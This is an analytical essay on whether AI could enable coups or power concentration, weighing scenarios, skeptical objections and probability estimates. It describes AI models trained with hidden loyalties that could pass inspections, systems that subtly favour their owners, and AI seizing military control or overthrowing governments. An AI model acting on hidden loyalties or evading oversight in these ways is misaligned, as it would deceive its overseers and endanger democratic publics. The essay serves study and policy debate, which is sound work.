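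Several LessWrong readers discussed how fear of a rival's coup could prompt one. One described a "cynical world" in which leaders respond to the report by installing allies at AI companies and acting against people they dislike, so that any coup is carried out by their own side. Somebody answered that this amounted to "doing a coup before someone else does". In another reply, someone called it a bad strategy because only one small group can win, any given person is unlikely to be in it, and allies can turn on each other. The first reader agreed but pointed out that during the Cold War both superpowers repeatedly installed dictators whose loyalty was doubtful. Leaders have often failed to cooperate even when it was the sensible choice.

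Readers wrote less about motives. One LessWrong commenter accused AI developers, rather than the people warning about them, of a hidden motive, writing that coups were "a feature, not a bug" because enabling them was the main reason for developing AI. In December 2025 Slashdot's *Are Warnings of Superintelligence 'Inevitability' Masking a Grab for Power?* drew attention to a more familiar charge. It discussed an essay by James O'Sullivan, a lecturer in digital humanities at University College Cork, who noted that the loudest prophets of superintelligence are the people building it.

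O'Sullivan's point applies better to chief executives than to Forethought, which studies AI but doesn't sell it. Researchers can also profit from alarm through grants and attention, but the sums in this field were small. In September 2025, the organization 80,000 Hours knew of only one public grant program for the problem, worth $4 million, and a few dozen people working on it.

No one in these discussions called the report paranoid. One reader came closest to ridicule by saying it would make a great episode of *Pinky and the Brain*, a cartoon about a laboratory mouse who tries to take over the world every night, but admitted the remark was silly.

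### Why the argument can look paranoid

A less friendly audience would have found more to ridicule in Hadshar's profile, which opens with a story set in the near future. In 2029, a company called Apex AI builds an AI that can do research as well as human scientists. The US government merges all American AI development under a secret council, where Apex gets three of the nine seats. In 2032, the president tries to block an Apex merger but gives up after the council's economic models predict a collapse. By 2035, a few executives decide everything important through AI systems that subtly favor them, and they no longer need to seize power openly, though they could.

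Stories with invented companies and exact dates resemble thrillers, and vivid details can make an unlikely sequence of events seem probable. 80,000 Hours warns readers that the scenario is made up and highly simplified, and that things could go in many other ways. The story therefore has no value as evidence, but is meant to show what the abstract terms mean.

The villains in such stories are unnamed, which can look as if the writer is hinting at real people but is afraid to identify them. Hadshar says she has no real actors in mind. Nathan Labenz, host of The Cognitive Revolution, emphasized in his introduction that Davidson doesn't believe anyone at a leading AI company is explicitly planning a coup. Davidson attributes the danger to ordinary ambition, competition and the convenience of obedient machines, not to the evil enemy of Hofstadter's paranoid style. He was less guarded later in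 the interview, when he said that some heads of AI companies are known to be very power-seeking and criticized President Trump by name. But he was criticizing conduct that other people could observe and judge, and he did not claim to have uncovered a plot.

Secrecy is a more serious problem, because an AI with a well-hidden loyalty could also pass an inspection. In the Apex story, even reassurance is suspect, because by the end people read only that there is nothing to worry about.

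One answer is to measure how well inspections work. Davidson favors exercises in which one team secretly builds a loyalty into a model and another tries to find it. Suppose people initially see a 10 percent chance that a model has a hidden loyalty, and inspectors never raise false alarms. If inspectors catch 90 percent of the loyalties planted in such exercises, a clean inspection lowers the chance to about 1 percent. If they catch only 20 percent, the chance falls to about 8 percent. A clean result can then reassure people by an amount anyone can calculate in advance, which a self-sealing theory would not allow.

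The calculation assumes that the planted loyalties are about as well hidden as real ones. 80,000 Hours gives reasons for optimism about detection. Testers can try models in many situations and examine how they work inside, and the unusual training that a secret loyalty requires might be easy to spot. But 80,000 Hours isn't confident that detection will be easy, because a company could refuse to give auditors enough access, or be so far ahead that nobody else's AI could detect what it had done.

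Critics can also point out that nobody has ever taken over a country with AI, and that coups almost never happen in mature democracies. Davidson accepts the second point for military coups, but he told AXRP that mature democracies have been much less secure against executive coups, in which an elected leader gradually removes the checks on his power. Venezuela was a fairly healthy democracy for decades in the twentieth century, but by 2020 most observers considered it authoritarian.

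Davidson also doubts that the military record would hold once robots replaced soldiers. American soldiers are strongly opposed to breaking the law and expect their colleagues to be too, so a president would struggle greatly to use them in a coup. He thinks the big change would come only when machines could replace people completely, since a leader whose staff use AI still needs the staff. He therefore concedes that a coup with something like today's drones would be harder, because the regular army might take back control.

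## Skeptical objections: why seizing power with AI may be hard

Davidson accepts that a leader needs his staff until machines can replace them completely. Several skeptics build on this point, and can agree that an army of obedient machines would be dangerous while doubting that anyone will own one in the coming decades, or that it would free a ruler from depending on other people.

### How quickly institutions adopt AI

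*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argues that AI will change institutions slowly. Researchers may invent a method quickly, but companies have to turn it into useful products, and organizations have to change how they work before the products make much difference. Narayanan and Kapoor expect this last stage to take decades, especially where mistakes are dangerous. Electricity barely raised the productivity of American factories for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first power station, because owners had to redesign their factories around production lines. A tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, missed two-thirds of cases when hospitals used it and gave doctors far too many false alarms. In August 2024, 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but so rarely that it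 accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours.

Narayanan and Kapoor also expect people to stay in charge. Organizations can restrict an AI system's access, monitor it and build in ways to stop it, and the two predict that more and more jobs will consist of this supervision. If they are right, a state run by machines is much further away than the five or ten years Davidson considers plausible, and legislators have time to prepare.

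However, their essay leaves out military AI, the kind that matters most to an AI-enabled coup. They think nuclear power is a better comparison than nuclear weapons for accidents with ordinary AI, but they don't extend this to military AI.

Some of their reasons for expecting delay are also weaker when the user wants power. A hospital has to care about false alarms, while a ruler who uses unreliable software to find dissidents may not mind if it accuses innocent people. Safety rules slow down a company, but a head of government may be able to waive them. He also doesn't have to wait for the whole economy to change if a few ministries and military units are enough. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) gives more general reasons why AI could differ from earlier automation: it automates mental work, can spread around the world, has uses in almost every field and matters to national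 security.

Narayanan and Kapoor list concentrated power, alongside inequality and mass surveillance, as a risk that becomes more important if AI is a normal technology. Their argument therefore counts against a sudden seizure of power by machines, but much less against the gradual oligarchy that Hadshar describes.

### Loyal officials, capable officials and the engineers

Dictators have always needed police officers, censors, generals and bureaucrats, and have rarely been able to trust them. The most capable subordinates are often the most dangerous, since a general who wins wars is also well placed to stage a coup. Many dictators have therefore promoted people for loyalty instead of talent. The political theorist Hannah Arendt wrote that they preferred "crackpots and fools". A dictator who chooses loyal mediocrities is safer from his own staff, but his government makes bad decisions and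 handles crises poorly. Political scientists call this the loyalty-competence trade-off.

In a 2026 article in *Foreign Affairs*, the security expert Bruce Schneier and a co-author argue that AI could ease the trade-off in two ways. The first is surveillance of officials, because a ruler who can detect disloyalty early can risk appointing capable people. A Chinese system called Zero Trust compared records from more than 150 government databases and flagged 8,700 officials for embezzlement and nepotism. It did not need informants, who have interests of their own.

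The second is to replace the officials. Margarita Simonyan, who runs the Russian broadcaster RT, has said that some of its presenters don't exist, so they need no salary and nobody can arrest them. They also can't protest against the war on air, as the Russian television employee Marina Ovsyannikova did in 2022. Russia's digital development minister has said that AI could replace half of the country's officials. In 2026 the prime minister of the United Arab Emirates announced that AI agents would take over half of the federal government's operations within two years.

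A minister's forecast and a prime minister's plan are weak evidence of what AI can do. Zero Trust is better evidence because it was put into use, and its history partly supports the skeptics. Local governments began to abandon it in 2019 under pressure from the officials it monitored. Narayanan and Kapoor expect institutions to adopt technology slowly, and in this case officials obstructed the system even in a one-party state.

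Schneier and his co-author think that a ruler who automates his government will still depend on the engineers who maintain and retrain its AI. They call these engineers "digital praetorians", after the guards who protected Roman emperors and sometimes replaced them. The ruler can't evaluate the engineers' work, and they can influence which threats he learns about and whom the police arrest. When the mercenary leader Yevgeny Prigozhin marched on Moscow in 2023, Vladimir Putin needed his security services to tell him what was happening. A future ruler might rely on software to sort intercepted messages and camera footage, and engineers who had made a deal with a challenger could delay its warnings by a few hours.

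Russia's treatment of its computer specialists suggests that such people have leverage. When many fled after the invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, the government offered those who stayed deferments from conscription and cheaper mortgages, and exempted their employers from taxes. It couldn't know which engineers it would need, and it couldn't train new ones quickly.

One good reply to this objection is that a few dozen engineers are much easier to watch and reward than an army. In 2011 Abu Dhabi's crown prince paid half a billion dollars for a foreign battalion to put down internal revolts, and the same sum would give fifty engineers $10 million each. Another is that AI might learn to do the engineers' work. Schneier and his co-author expect AI to need human staff for the foreseeable future, but the scenario of a chief executive who has replaced his researchers with obedient AI assumes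 that it won't.

The third reply is that engineers who can bring down a ruler may not return power to a wider group. Rome's Praetorian Guard, for example, once auctioned the empire to the highest bidder. A dictator who depends on a small technical staff is less secure, but if the staff choose the next dictator, power is just as concentrated as before.

Foreign suppliers are another possible check, because most autocracies can't build the most advanced AI themselves. OpenAI and Oracle, both American companies, are to operate the Emirates' giant new data center in Abu Dhabi. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's two most advanced models, and the company shut them off for everyone until the government lifted the order on June 30. An autocrat whose ministries ran on those models would have suddenly lost access to them. This is a strong objection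 to the idea that AI could enable a coup in a small country that depends on foreign models. But this check doesn't protect Americans from their own president, whose administration issued the order.

### Could AI defeat or replace an army?

In *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios*, Steckler (2026) argues that taking over a modern military would be much harder than many AI researchers suppose. He once commanded a US Army company with about $400 million worth of attack helicopters, drones, vehicles and small arms. He writes that AI agents in control of the entire internet and power grid could have disabled virtually none of it.

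Steckler, writing about AI takeover, thinks an AI that wanted to overthrow a government would have to take control of existing weapons, build its own, persuade or frighten military leaders into standing down, or do some combination of these. The American armed forces have more than two million troops and about 750 foreign bases. Most of their equipment is physically guarded, needs human operators and has no connection to the internet. Even the drones that armies call "AI-enabled" mostly have human pilots and need people to launch them.

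An AI could therefore seize the arsenal only after the military had replaced much of it, and armies replace equipment slowly. Some American cavalry units still rode horses in the 1940s, about 30 years after machine guns and motor vehicles had made horse cavalry obsolete. The Defense Department used 8-inch floppy disks, a 1970s technology, in its nuclear command system until 2019. Steckler says that an AI could overcome any one of the obstacles but probably not all of them, and that people would grow more alert to the danger while it tried.

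Some of these obstacles are much lower for a person using AI, especially a head of government. The table applies Steckler's argument to both kinds of human plotter.

| What the takeover needs | AI acting alone | Head of government using AI | Company leader using AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| A wish for power | Uncertain | Human ambition | Human ambition |
| Existing weapons | Must get past guards, crews and offline equipment | Often has legal command, though crews can refuse | Must get past guards and crews unless the military relies on the company's AI |
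| New weapons | Must capture or build factories, or persuade people to make them | Can order them openly | Must buy or build them without alarming the government |
| Soldiers who stand aside | Must deceive or threaten their leaders | Can order them to | Must deceive or threaten their leaders, or ally with one |

Of the points in Steckler's argument, the need for crews applies best to human plotters. A president can order a helicopter company to fire on protesters, but its pilots and mechanics can refuse. As long as most weapons need people to operate them, a president needs the same cooperation as any earlier ruler. Steckler also assumes that people would have to be careless to give AI so much military power, but a president planning a coup would do so deliberately and could describe each step as modernization.

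Some people who have studied military AI expect crews to disappear faster. Paul Scharre, a former Army Ranger who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, told the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez that militaries don't necessarily want to remove people from their decisions, but that competition in war may push them to. He asked what an AI would have done in the place of Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer on duty in 1983 when a warning system reported five American missiles. Petrov reasoned that a real attack would involve many more and correctly judged the report a false alarm. If a country's machines react faster than people can think, there may be no time for someone like Petrov to intervene or for a soldier to refuse an illegal order.

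Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the *AI 2027* scenario, also told Rodriguez that physical infrastructure would be the main bottleneck once AI matched people at mental work, but he expects the economy to transform rapidly and remove it. In his 2026 lectures, Christiano went further and warned that an out-of-control group of AI systems might try to overthrow a government as early as 2027, and could succeed. He thinks AI would have advantages in hacking, persuasion, drones, robots and the design of new weapons.

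Steckler's evidence is better for the next few years because he describes equipment that exists. His historical cases show that militaries change slowly in peacetime, but they can change quickly in a war they might lose. Kokotajlo's reply depends on AI speeding up factories, supply chains and construction, which nobody has yet seen it do on close to the scale he describes. If it did, past rates of replacement would be a poor guide to future ones.

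Other skeptics doubt that better AI would bring victory at all. Perry World House's *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* ridicules a popular essay by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, which predicts that AGI will give its owner an overwhelming military advantage and the ability to overthrow the US government. Many wars are limited conflicts in which political will matters more than technology, as the United States learned in Vietnam. This is a sound reason to doubt that one country could easily use AI to conquer the others. It is a weaker reason to doubt that AI could help with a coup, because the plotters already live in the country and need to hold only its capital and main institutions.

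### A company that governments can't do without

Cotra suggests that a company might get around Steckler's guards and offline equipment without attacking the armed forces, if they had come to depend on the company. Cotra compares this dependence to police officers needing cars because criminals have them. AI can now find so many flaws in important software that developers need AI to fix them in time. Auditors may need AI to catch AI-assisted fraud, and the public may need it to filter out unusually persuasive propaganda. If intelligent drones could hunt down anyone, the police might need their own drones. Eventually, every military might rely on AI for protection from other militaries' AI.

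This danger can arise without anyone planning a coup. Each user adopts AI for protection, which becomes dangerous if one company's systems are so much better that nothing else can defend against them.

Cotra's argument is weakest on how much of a state could depend on one supplier. Software companies may already need AI to find flaws in their code, but Steckler's helicopters can fly without it. A government that saw itself becoming dependent could also keep older equipment as a backup, buy from a second company or take over the first. The argument works best if the change happens too fast for a government to do any of these things.

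Cotra proposes two laws to reduce the danger. One would require a company to sell any model it uses internally, so that its executives could not keep the best AI to themselves. The other would require companies to train models to obey the law instead of the company, with internal controls to stop a chief executive from secretly changing this. Outside inspectors would have to check that companies complied with both. Selling every model would give more people access to dangerous capabilities, so the first law would need an exception for models that could help people build biological weapons. A company could try to abuse that exception.

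### Whether competition would prevent a lasting lead

If several companies have equally good AI, none of them can easily overpower a state. In *What if a few AI companies end up with all the money and power?*, the economics writer Noah Smith (2026) recalls wondering in December 2025 whether AI would be like airlines or solar power, important industries that earn little profit because so many companies compete. The economist Jason Furman had written that the leading edge of AI was "fiercely competitive".

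By April 2026 Smith was less confident. AI agents that write software were earning enormous sums, and OpenAI and Anthropic seemed to dominate the business of making and renting out models. Meta and xAI, which had recently been at or near the front, seemed unable to keep up. Smith also thought the two leaders might stay ahead because attackers and defenders in computer security each need AI at least as good as the other side's, so neither can settle for a cheaper model. He expected the same in financial trading, lawsuits and fraud prevention.

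This is Cotra's argument about dependence, seen from the seller's side. Customers who can't defend themselves with second-best AI will pay the leader whatever it charges, and the leader can spend the money on staying ahead. Smith warned that in the extreme case a small number of people might hold all the power in the world.

His evidence doesn't establish a permanent lead. Two dominant companies are still rivals, and Smith thought Google and the Chinese developers might catch up if progress slowed. Cotra puts Google alongside the two leaders, and competition has kept all three close for the last couple of years. But there was no intelligence explosion in those years, so they can't rule out the much larger gap that Cotra fears in one.

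Competition among AI developers also depends on suppliers that face much less competition, notably Nvidia for chips and TSMC for manufacturing them. A government that controlled access to chips could decide which developers could keep competing. That control might stop a company leader who grew too powerful, but it would also give a head of government a way to control the whole industry.

Rivalry among AI companies protects the public even less from a head of government who is a customer of them all. Anthropic has been in a dispute with the US Department of Defense over its refusal to let its models run fully autonomous weapons. If Anthropic were the only capable supplier, its refusal could stop such a project. When there are several suppliers, the government can look for a more willing one. Competition can therefore make a coup by a president easier, even though it makes one by a company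 leader harder. It also does little to address Ball's concern that states will no longer need the cooperation of their people.

### Whether citizens would resist

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) complains that many accounts of AI catastrophe leave out organized opposition. He criticizes *Gradual Disempowerment* and a similar scenario by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh. In both, he says, each harm makes the others worse, and society slides toward disaster without meaningful resistance. He finds this unrealistic because people interpret what is happening to them, form coalitions and try to change it. They may act long before the technology arrives, just as depositors who expect a bank to fail can empty it while it is still solvent.

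His objection also applies to AI-enabled coups, since a plan to replace soldiers with robots would alarm soldiers, judges and opposition parties while they still had power. It is weaker against a plot that moves too fast or too quietly to provoke them. A leader can also become unbeatable by seeming so, since Singh's account of coups suggests that officers may join whoever they think has already won.

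AI might help the opposition too. *AI and democracy* (Page, 2026) describes a hopeful future in which citizens use AI agents to check politicians' claims against the evidence and their past statements, which now takes time and expertise. Its other scenario resembles the surveillance state in *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. *The Disruptive Politics of AI* (Feldstein, 2026) finds that AI gives authoritarian leaders scale, speed and efficiency, but also helps activists organize and makes corruption harder to hide.

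AI can help citizens expose what a ruler has done, but that doesn't by itself give them a way to stop him. Exposure usually works because voters, judges or soldiers act on it. Citizens with good AI could still organize a general strike, which would hurt a government that needed their work. If machines did that work, the strikers would have little leverage, even if they could prove every charge against the government. Resistance is therefore most likely to succeed before much of that work is automated.

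### Forethought's estimate of 23 percent

In November 2026, Forethought's newsletter published an estimate by nonplus that, if obedient superintelligence is developed this century, there is a 23 percent chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future. nonplus reached this figure by adding up the chances of several separate routes to control.

Heads of government account for most of this risk. The two largest routes are an autocracy overtaking the democracies in AI and a democratic head of government joining forces with a leading AI company. Routes that involve only company leaders add up to about 8 percent, roughly a third of the total.

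For a company leader, the main obstacle is their own government, and the history of the East India Company suggests that this obstacle is real. According to *AI компаниите се борят за властта на правителствата*, a Bulgarian report of Mukunda's Bloomberg column, the company had an army of about 260,000, roughly twice the size of Britain's. Britain still took over its army and territory after the Indian uprising of 1857. But that was more than 90 years after the company won the right to tax Bengal, and in the 1770s nearly a quarter of members of the House of Commons had owned its shares or taken its money. A government may be able to stop a company but be slow to do so, especially if members of the government profit from the company.

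The same obstacle largely disappears when a head of government is the company's partner. He can approve its contracts, keep regulators away and call the project a matter of national security, while the company supplies AI that would take the government years to build itself. Congress, the courts and the other companies could still resist. When an autocracy tries to overtake the democracies, its rivals can deny it chips and speed up their own work, but its leader faces fewer people at home with the power to refuse.

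The 23 percent estimate assumes that superintelligence will arrive by 2100 and that AI will be obedient, which removes many of the objections in advance. Someone who doubts the first assumption can still accept the estimate, because it is conditional on that assumption. Steckler's examples of delays of 30 or 40 years don't count strongly against the estimate either, because a century leaves time for even very slow institutions to adopt AI. The assumption of obedience excludes AI takeover, and therefore also a plotter's fear that his machines will betray him.

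Steckler and nonplus also combine probabilities differently. Steckler stresses that many things would have to go right for a takeover. If it needed six independent steps, each with a 70 percent chance, it would have only about a 12 percent chance of succeeding. But steps that depend on the same underlying ability tend to succeed or fail together. An AI that could run a weapons factory might also be good at deceiving generals, so the chance of both would be higher than multiplying their separate chances suggests.

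The figure from nonplus covers several routes to seizing power, and only one has to work, so someone could think each route unlikely and still arrive at a substantial total. With invented numbers, for example, five independent routes with a 5 percent chance each would give a total chance of about 23 percent. That total is too high if every route faces the same obstacle, such as soldiers who can't be replaced, because that obstacle could block all of them.

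According to nonplus, the estimates have wide ranges and combine gut feelings with a simple model whose inputs are also gut feelings. The model can make the estimates consistent with one another, but it can't make them more accurate than those inputs. The ranking of the routes may be more useful than the total. It rests on the argument that a government can restrain a company more easily than anyone can restrain the government, which people can assess without accepting any of the percentages.

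### Evidence that would favor each side

The Emirates' plan to have AI agents run half of the federal government's operations by 2028 will test Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast of slow change. The forecast will look much weaker if the plan meets its target and the officials who used to do the work have gone. If officials still check the agents' decisions, or ministries have quietly dropped the plan as Chinese local governments dropped Zero Trust, the skeptics will have a good example from a country where the ruler wanted the change.

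Steckler's argument depends less on how many drones an army buys than on how many people it needs to use them. A military with a million drones would still depend on its soldiers if it needed one to launch each drone. An exercise in which a large force needed almost no staff for planning, launch, repair and resupply would be evidence against him, as would a factory that built such weapons with almost no workers.

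Engineers' ability to refuse is harder to observe, because a ruler would hide a mutiny among them. Resignations from AI companies offer some evidence. If essential researchers quit over an order they considered illegal and the work stopped, that would support the view that people still have a veto. It would be worrying if AI systems replaced them and the project continued on schedule.

The most useful measure of competition may be the gap between the best model a company uses internally and the best one that anybody else can buy. Companies can look evenly matched in public even when one of them has a much better model it hasn't released. The skeptics' case would be stronger if this gap stayed at a few months and gave the company little extra ability, even after AI had taken over most AI research. If the company instead used each private model to build a better one, and rivals fell further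 behind each time, Cotra's fear would become much more plausible, and governments might have only months to respond.

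## How much weight a speculative probability should carry

Waiting for evidence of this kind may mean acting too late, but a government that acts sooner has to rely on estimates of the danger, which differ enormously. L'Express reports in *La probabilité que l'IA détruise l'humanité* that in recent months people in the AI industry have put the chance that AI wipes out humanity at 0.1 percent, 10 percent and even 100 percent. Members of the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, have estimated the chance that an AI company's chief executive uses AI to become a dictator. Their estimates range from 2 to 20 percent, assuming that AI systems don't take over first.

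### Past cases, theories and track records

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that forecasts of human extinction from AI are guesses and that governments should not act on them. They ask how a forecaster could persuade a skeptic that such an estimate is sound.

People usually estimate a probability by counting past cases. An insurer estimates a driver's risk of an accident from the records of similar drivers, and a different choice of records might change the answer by 20 percent or so. No such records exist for human extinction. Forecasters have looked at extinct animals, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people, but Narayanan and Kapoor think none of these indicates whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so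 uncertain*, the blogger titotal points out that counting the deaths AI has already caused would probably give a very low risk, but that estimate would apply only to today's technology.

This objection is weaker for AI-enabled coups, because people have seized power many times before. Davidson put the chance of a coup in the United States without AI at around 2 percent, which readers can compare with the record of past coups and of elected leaders who dismantled their democracies. But he raised the figure to 10 percent largely because of AI, and there is no record of a coup in which machines replaced soldiers.

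A good theory can support a probability estimate when there are no past cases. Nobody has seen an asteroid cause a global catastrophe, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can estimate from them how often large ones should happen. Homeland Security News Wire's *In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence* recommends the example of the scientists who worried in 1942 that an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere. They calculated that the heat would escape faster than the reaction could produce it, and the first test went ahead three years later. Nobody can do a similar calculation for how a general would respond if a president sent robots into the capital.

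Without past cases or a theory, a forecaster can still ask people to trust a good track record. Narayanan and Kapoor use a thought experiment to show why this fails for rare events. Two forecasters know the true probability of everything they forecast. One always reports it, and the other does too, except that she never goes below 1 percent. She therefore gives a one-in-a-million event ten thousand times its real chance. If the true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the two disagree about only one event in a hundred, and their scores hardly differ even then. The Brier score, for example, is the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, so the penalty for a 1 percent forecast of something that doesn't happen is only 0.0001. Each would have to make on the order of a trillion forecasts for the better forecaster to have a 95 percent chance of coming out ahead. With the logarithmic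 score, which penalizes confident mistakes more heavily, they would still need about a hundred million.

A forecaster who gave a 10 percent chance to each of a hundred unrelated events, none of which happened, would soon look foolish. This thought experiment applies best to low estimates, but a 10 percent estimate for an AI-enabled coup is hard to check this way because there aren't a hundred similar events to compare it with.

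People will be able to see whether smaller AI disasters happen, which may tell them something about the chances of larger ones. Harford describes a project involving the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock, in which AI forecasters estimate the chances of AI-caused losses that start at a billion pounds or a thousand lives. The forecasters put the chance that AI kills about a billion people by 2050 at less than 5 percent. In a similar project on concentrated power, forecasters could estimate the chance that a military unit will run without human crews by a certain date, or that auditors will find a hidden loyalty in a commercial model.

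Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that most estimates of extinction risk are too high. People who believe AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about existential risk may be more likely to take up forecasting. Scoring rules could also push estimates up. Under the logarithmic score, a forecaster who gives an event zero probability receives an infinite penalty if it happens, while exaggerating a rare risk barely worsens the score. An unsure forecaster therefore scores best by choosing a number from the top of the range they consider plausible.

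They find the reasons people might underestimate the risk less persuasive and leave them out for a political reason, which is that a democracy shouldn't restrict people's freedom because of a controversial belief that reasonable people can reject. Whoever wants restrictions therefore has to justify the probability estimate. One reader replied that the same uncertainty undermines the essay's own claim that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk, since it is hard to see how anyone could know that if nobody can estimate the risk. The political argument is also much weaker against safeguards that restrict the powerful. A rule against military robots personally obeying one man doesn't restrict ordinary citizens' freedom, and democracies usually expect the person who wants more power to justify it.

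When the essay reappeared in October 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in a new introduction that the estimates had become no more rigorous in two years. They added that they did not think forecasters meant to mislead anyone. Both support numerical forecasts in general, and Narayanan advises a panel of AI experts run by the Forecasting Research Institute.

In November the Breakthrough Journal essay recommended checking how each catastrophe would happen as well as the mathematics. Its example is a 2025 study by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, which found that AI could not cause extinction through nuclear war because there are too few working warheads. The study considered extinction through climate change plausible, since AI might secretly produce huge quantities of potent greenhouse gases. The essay argues that an AI that could secretly take over so much industry might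 also be able to make more warheads. It also argues that extinction is the wrong standard, because a nuclear war that killed hundreds of millions would be unthinkable even if others survived. Steckler took roughly this approach to military takeover when he asked who guards, crews and launches each weapon, and his answers are useful without a percentage.

### What happens if nobody gives a number

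The economist Tyler Cowen drew a more sweeping conclusion in March 2023, recommending "radical agnosticism" about AI, which treats every specific scenario as pretty unlikely. His essay, which The Free Press reprinted as *There Is No Turning Back on AI* (Cowen, 2023), argued that nobody in Gutenberg's time could have foreseen what the printing press would do. The press made the scientific revolution possible, and it also spread the writings of Lenin and Hitler. Cowen concluded that society should go ahead with AI.

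Scott Alexander replied in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, that Cowen had gone from "we have no idea what will happen" to "it will be fine". He asked readers to imagine that astronomers had spotted a 100-mile-long alien starship heading for Earth. Nobody would know what to expect, but few people would find that reassuring.

Alexander considered several ways to defend Cowen's argument. Cowen might mean that hardly anything has ever threatened to kill all humans, so the base rate is very low. Humanity has survived about a hundred major inventions, but Alexander countered that more intelligent human species have replaced their predecessors about a dozen times, and counting those cases instead gives a base rate near 100 percent. Cowen might also mean that extinction is only one of a hundred possibilities. Alexander replied that the aliens on the starship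 could be scientists, missionaries or uranium buyers, but thinking of more harmless reasons for their visit doesn't make the ship safer. Finally, Cowen might mean that people should ignore a danger until someone proves it. Alexander compared this to doctors saying there was no evidence that the new coronavirus could spread between humans, when nobody had yet studied the question.

Alexander concluded that people have to make a best guess, and his own was a 33 percent chance of extinction. His argument doesn't depend on that number. A legislature that rejects a safeguard because nobody knows the probability of a danger has still treated the danger as too small to justify the safeguard.

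He was less convincing when he said that a person with no idea whether a statement is true should give it a 50 percent chance. It can't be 50 percent likely that a company leader ends up in control of a country, 50 percent likely that a president does, and 50 percent likely that nobody does. The answer depends on how one divides the possibilities, as it did with the aliens.

Cowen also had a better argument, which Alexander did not address in his reply. Cowen thought that Americans had enjoyed an unusually long period of safety without radical technological change, and that it was about to end whatever they did about AI. Stopping AI would therefore not keep the world as it was, and China might build the technology instead. This is a reason to doubt the benefits of a halt, but not to reject a rule about whom military AI obeys. The argument also relies on Cowen's own forecasts, including that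 AI would do considerably more good than harm. A commenter on *Response to Tyler Cowen's Existential Risk* observed that if people were really that uncertain, optimists would become more pessimistic and pessimists more optimistic.

Forecasters can express ignorance and still give numbers. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, describes a six-sided die of which you have seen three sides, one with a star and two blank. Between one and four of the six sides must therefore have a star. You might reasonably estimate the chance of rolling a star at one in three, the share among the sides you have seen. Lohn uses "Belief" for the strength of the evidence in favor of an outcome, here 1/6, and "Plausibility" for what remains after subtracting the evidence against it from 1, here 4/6.

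A single probability conceals how much of a forecast is ignorance. A forecaster who gives catastrophe a 25 percent chance might assign 25 percent to evidence for it, 75 percent to evidence against it, and nothing to ignorance. Or she might assign 0.1 percent to evidence for it, 0.3 percent to evidence against it, and 99.6 percent to ignorance. In both cases, a quarter of her evidence favors catastrophe. *We're all going to die?* makes a similar distinction between risk and uncertainty, and accepts percentages as long as nobody mistakes a person's confidence for lottery odds. Lohn's method would help a legislator see that experts who disagree may be equally ignorant. But the legislator would still have to decide how to vote after hearing that catastrophe has a Belief of 0.1 percent and a Plausibility of 99.7 percent.

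### When a safeguard is worth its cost

A simplified example shows when the choice of number matters. Suppose a safeguard costs 1 unit and removes 10 percent of the risk that a small group takes permanent control of a country. If that outcome would be a loss of 100 units, and its probability without the safeguard is p, the expected benefit is

0.1 × p × 100 = 10p

The safeguard is worth adopting if 10p is more than 1, which means p must be above 10 percent. The last column of the table shows the result when the loss is 100,000 units, a figure that includes everything future generations would lose.

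| Probability of the outcome | Expected benefit if the loss is 100 | Expected benefit if the loss is 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1 | 100 |
| 10% | 1 | 1,000 |
| 23% | 2.3 | 2,300 |

If the loss is 100, a person who believes the 1 percent estimate should reject the safeguard, and one who believes 23 percent should accept it. At 10 percent, the safeguard breaks even. If the loss is 100,000, the break-even probability falls to 0.01 percent, and all three estimates justify the safeguard. People who seem to disagree about a forecast may therefore disagree about how much the lives of people not yet born should count. A commenter on Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* thought that a 2 percent and a 17 percent chance of extinction call for very similar policies. That is true if the loss is enormous, but with a loss of 100, only the 17 percent estimate would justify this safeguard.

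Homeland Security News Wire complains that almost any sacrifice seems tolerable when weighed against extinction. But a very large loss also magnifies a safeguard's side effects. If a law against coups by chief executives raised the chance of a permanent dictatorship under a president by a tenth of a percentage point, the expected harm would be 0.1 units if the loss were 100 and 100 units if it were 100,000. That would cancel the benefit in the table's 1 percent row. Large stakes can justify spending a great deal on prevention, but they don't show which policies prevent more harm than they cause.

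The value of p should also be estimated as if the safeguard under discussion did not exist. Another commenter on Hanania's article suspected that some optimistic forecasters already assume governments will ban or seriously restrict AI. If a forecaster gives a coup a 1 percent chance because she expects strict rules on military AI, it would be a mistake to use that figure as an argument against those rules. A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay thought this problem was worse for AI than for climate change, because companies make their AI systems more controllable in the normal course of business and nobody can say what would happen without any precautions.

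### What the 23 percent assumes

nonplus's estimate of 23 percent, a sum of several routes to control, applies only if superintelligence arrives this century and AI obeys the people who control it. Suppose a reader gives each condition an independent 50 percent chance. The probability that both conditions hold and a small group takes control is then 0.5 × 0.5 × 23 percent, or 5.75 percent. With a loss of 100, the expected benefit of the safeguard falls from 2.3 to 0.575 and it is no longer worth its cost. The reader can think this while fully agreeing with nonplus about what would happen if both conditions held.

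The 5.75 percent excludes every case in which either condition fails. A small group might still take control in those cases, with weaker AI or with systems that obey it most of the time. If the chance of a takeover in those cases were 2 percent, the total would rise to 7.25 percent. That chance would have to be about 5.7 percent for the total to reach the 10 percent threshold.

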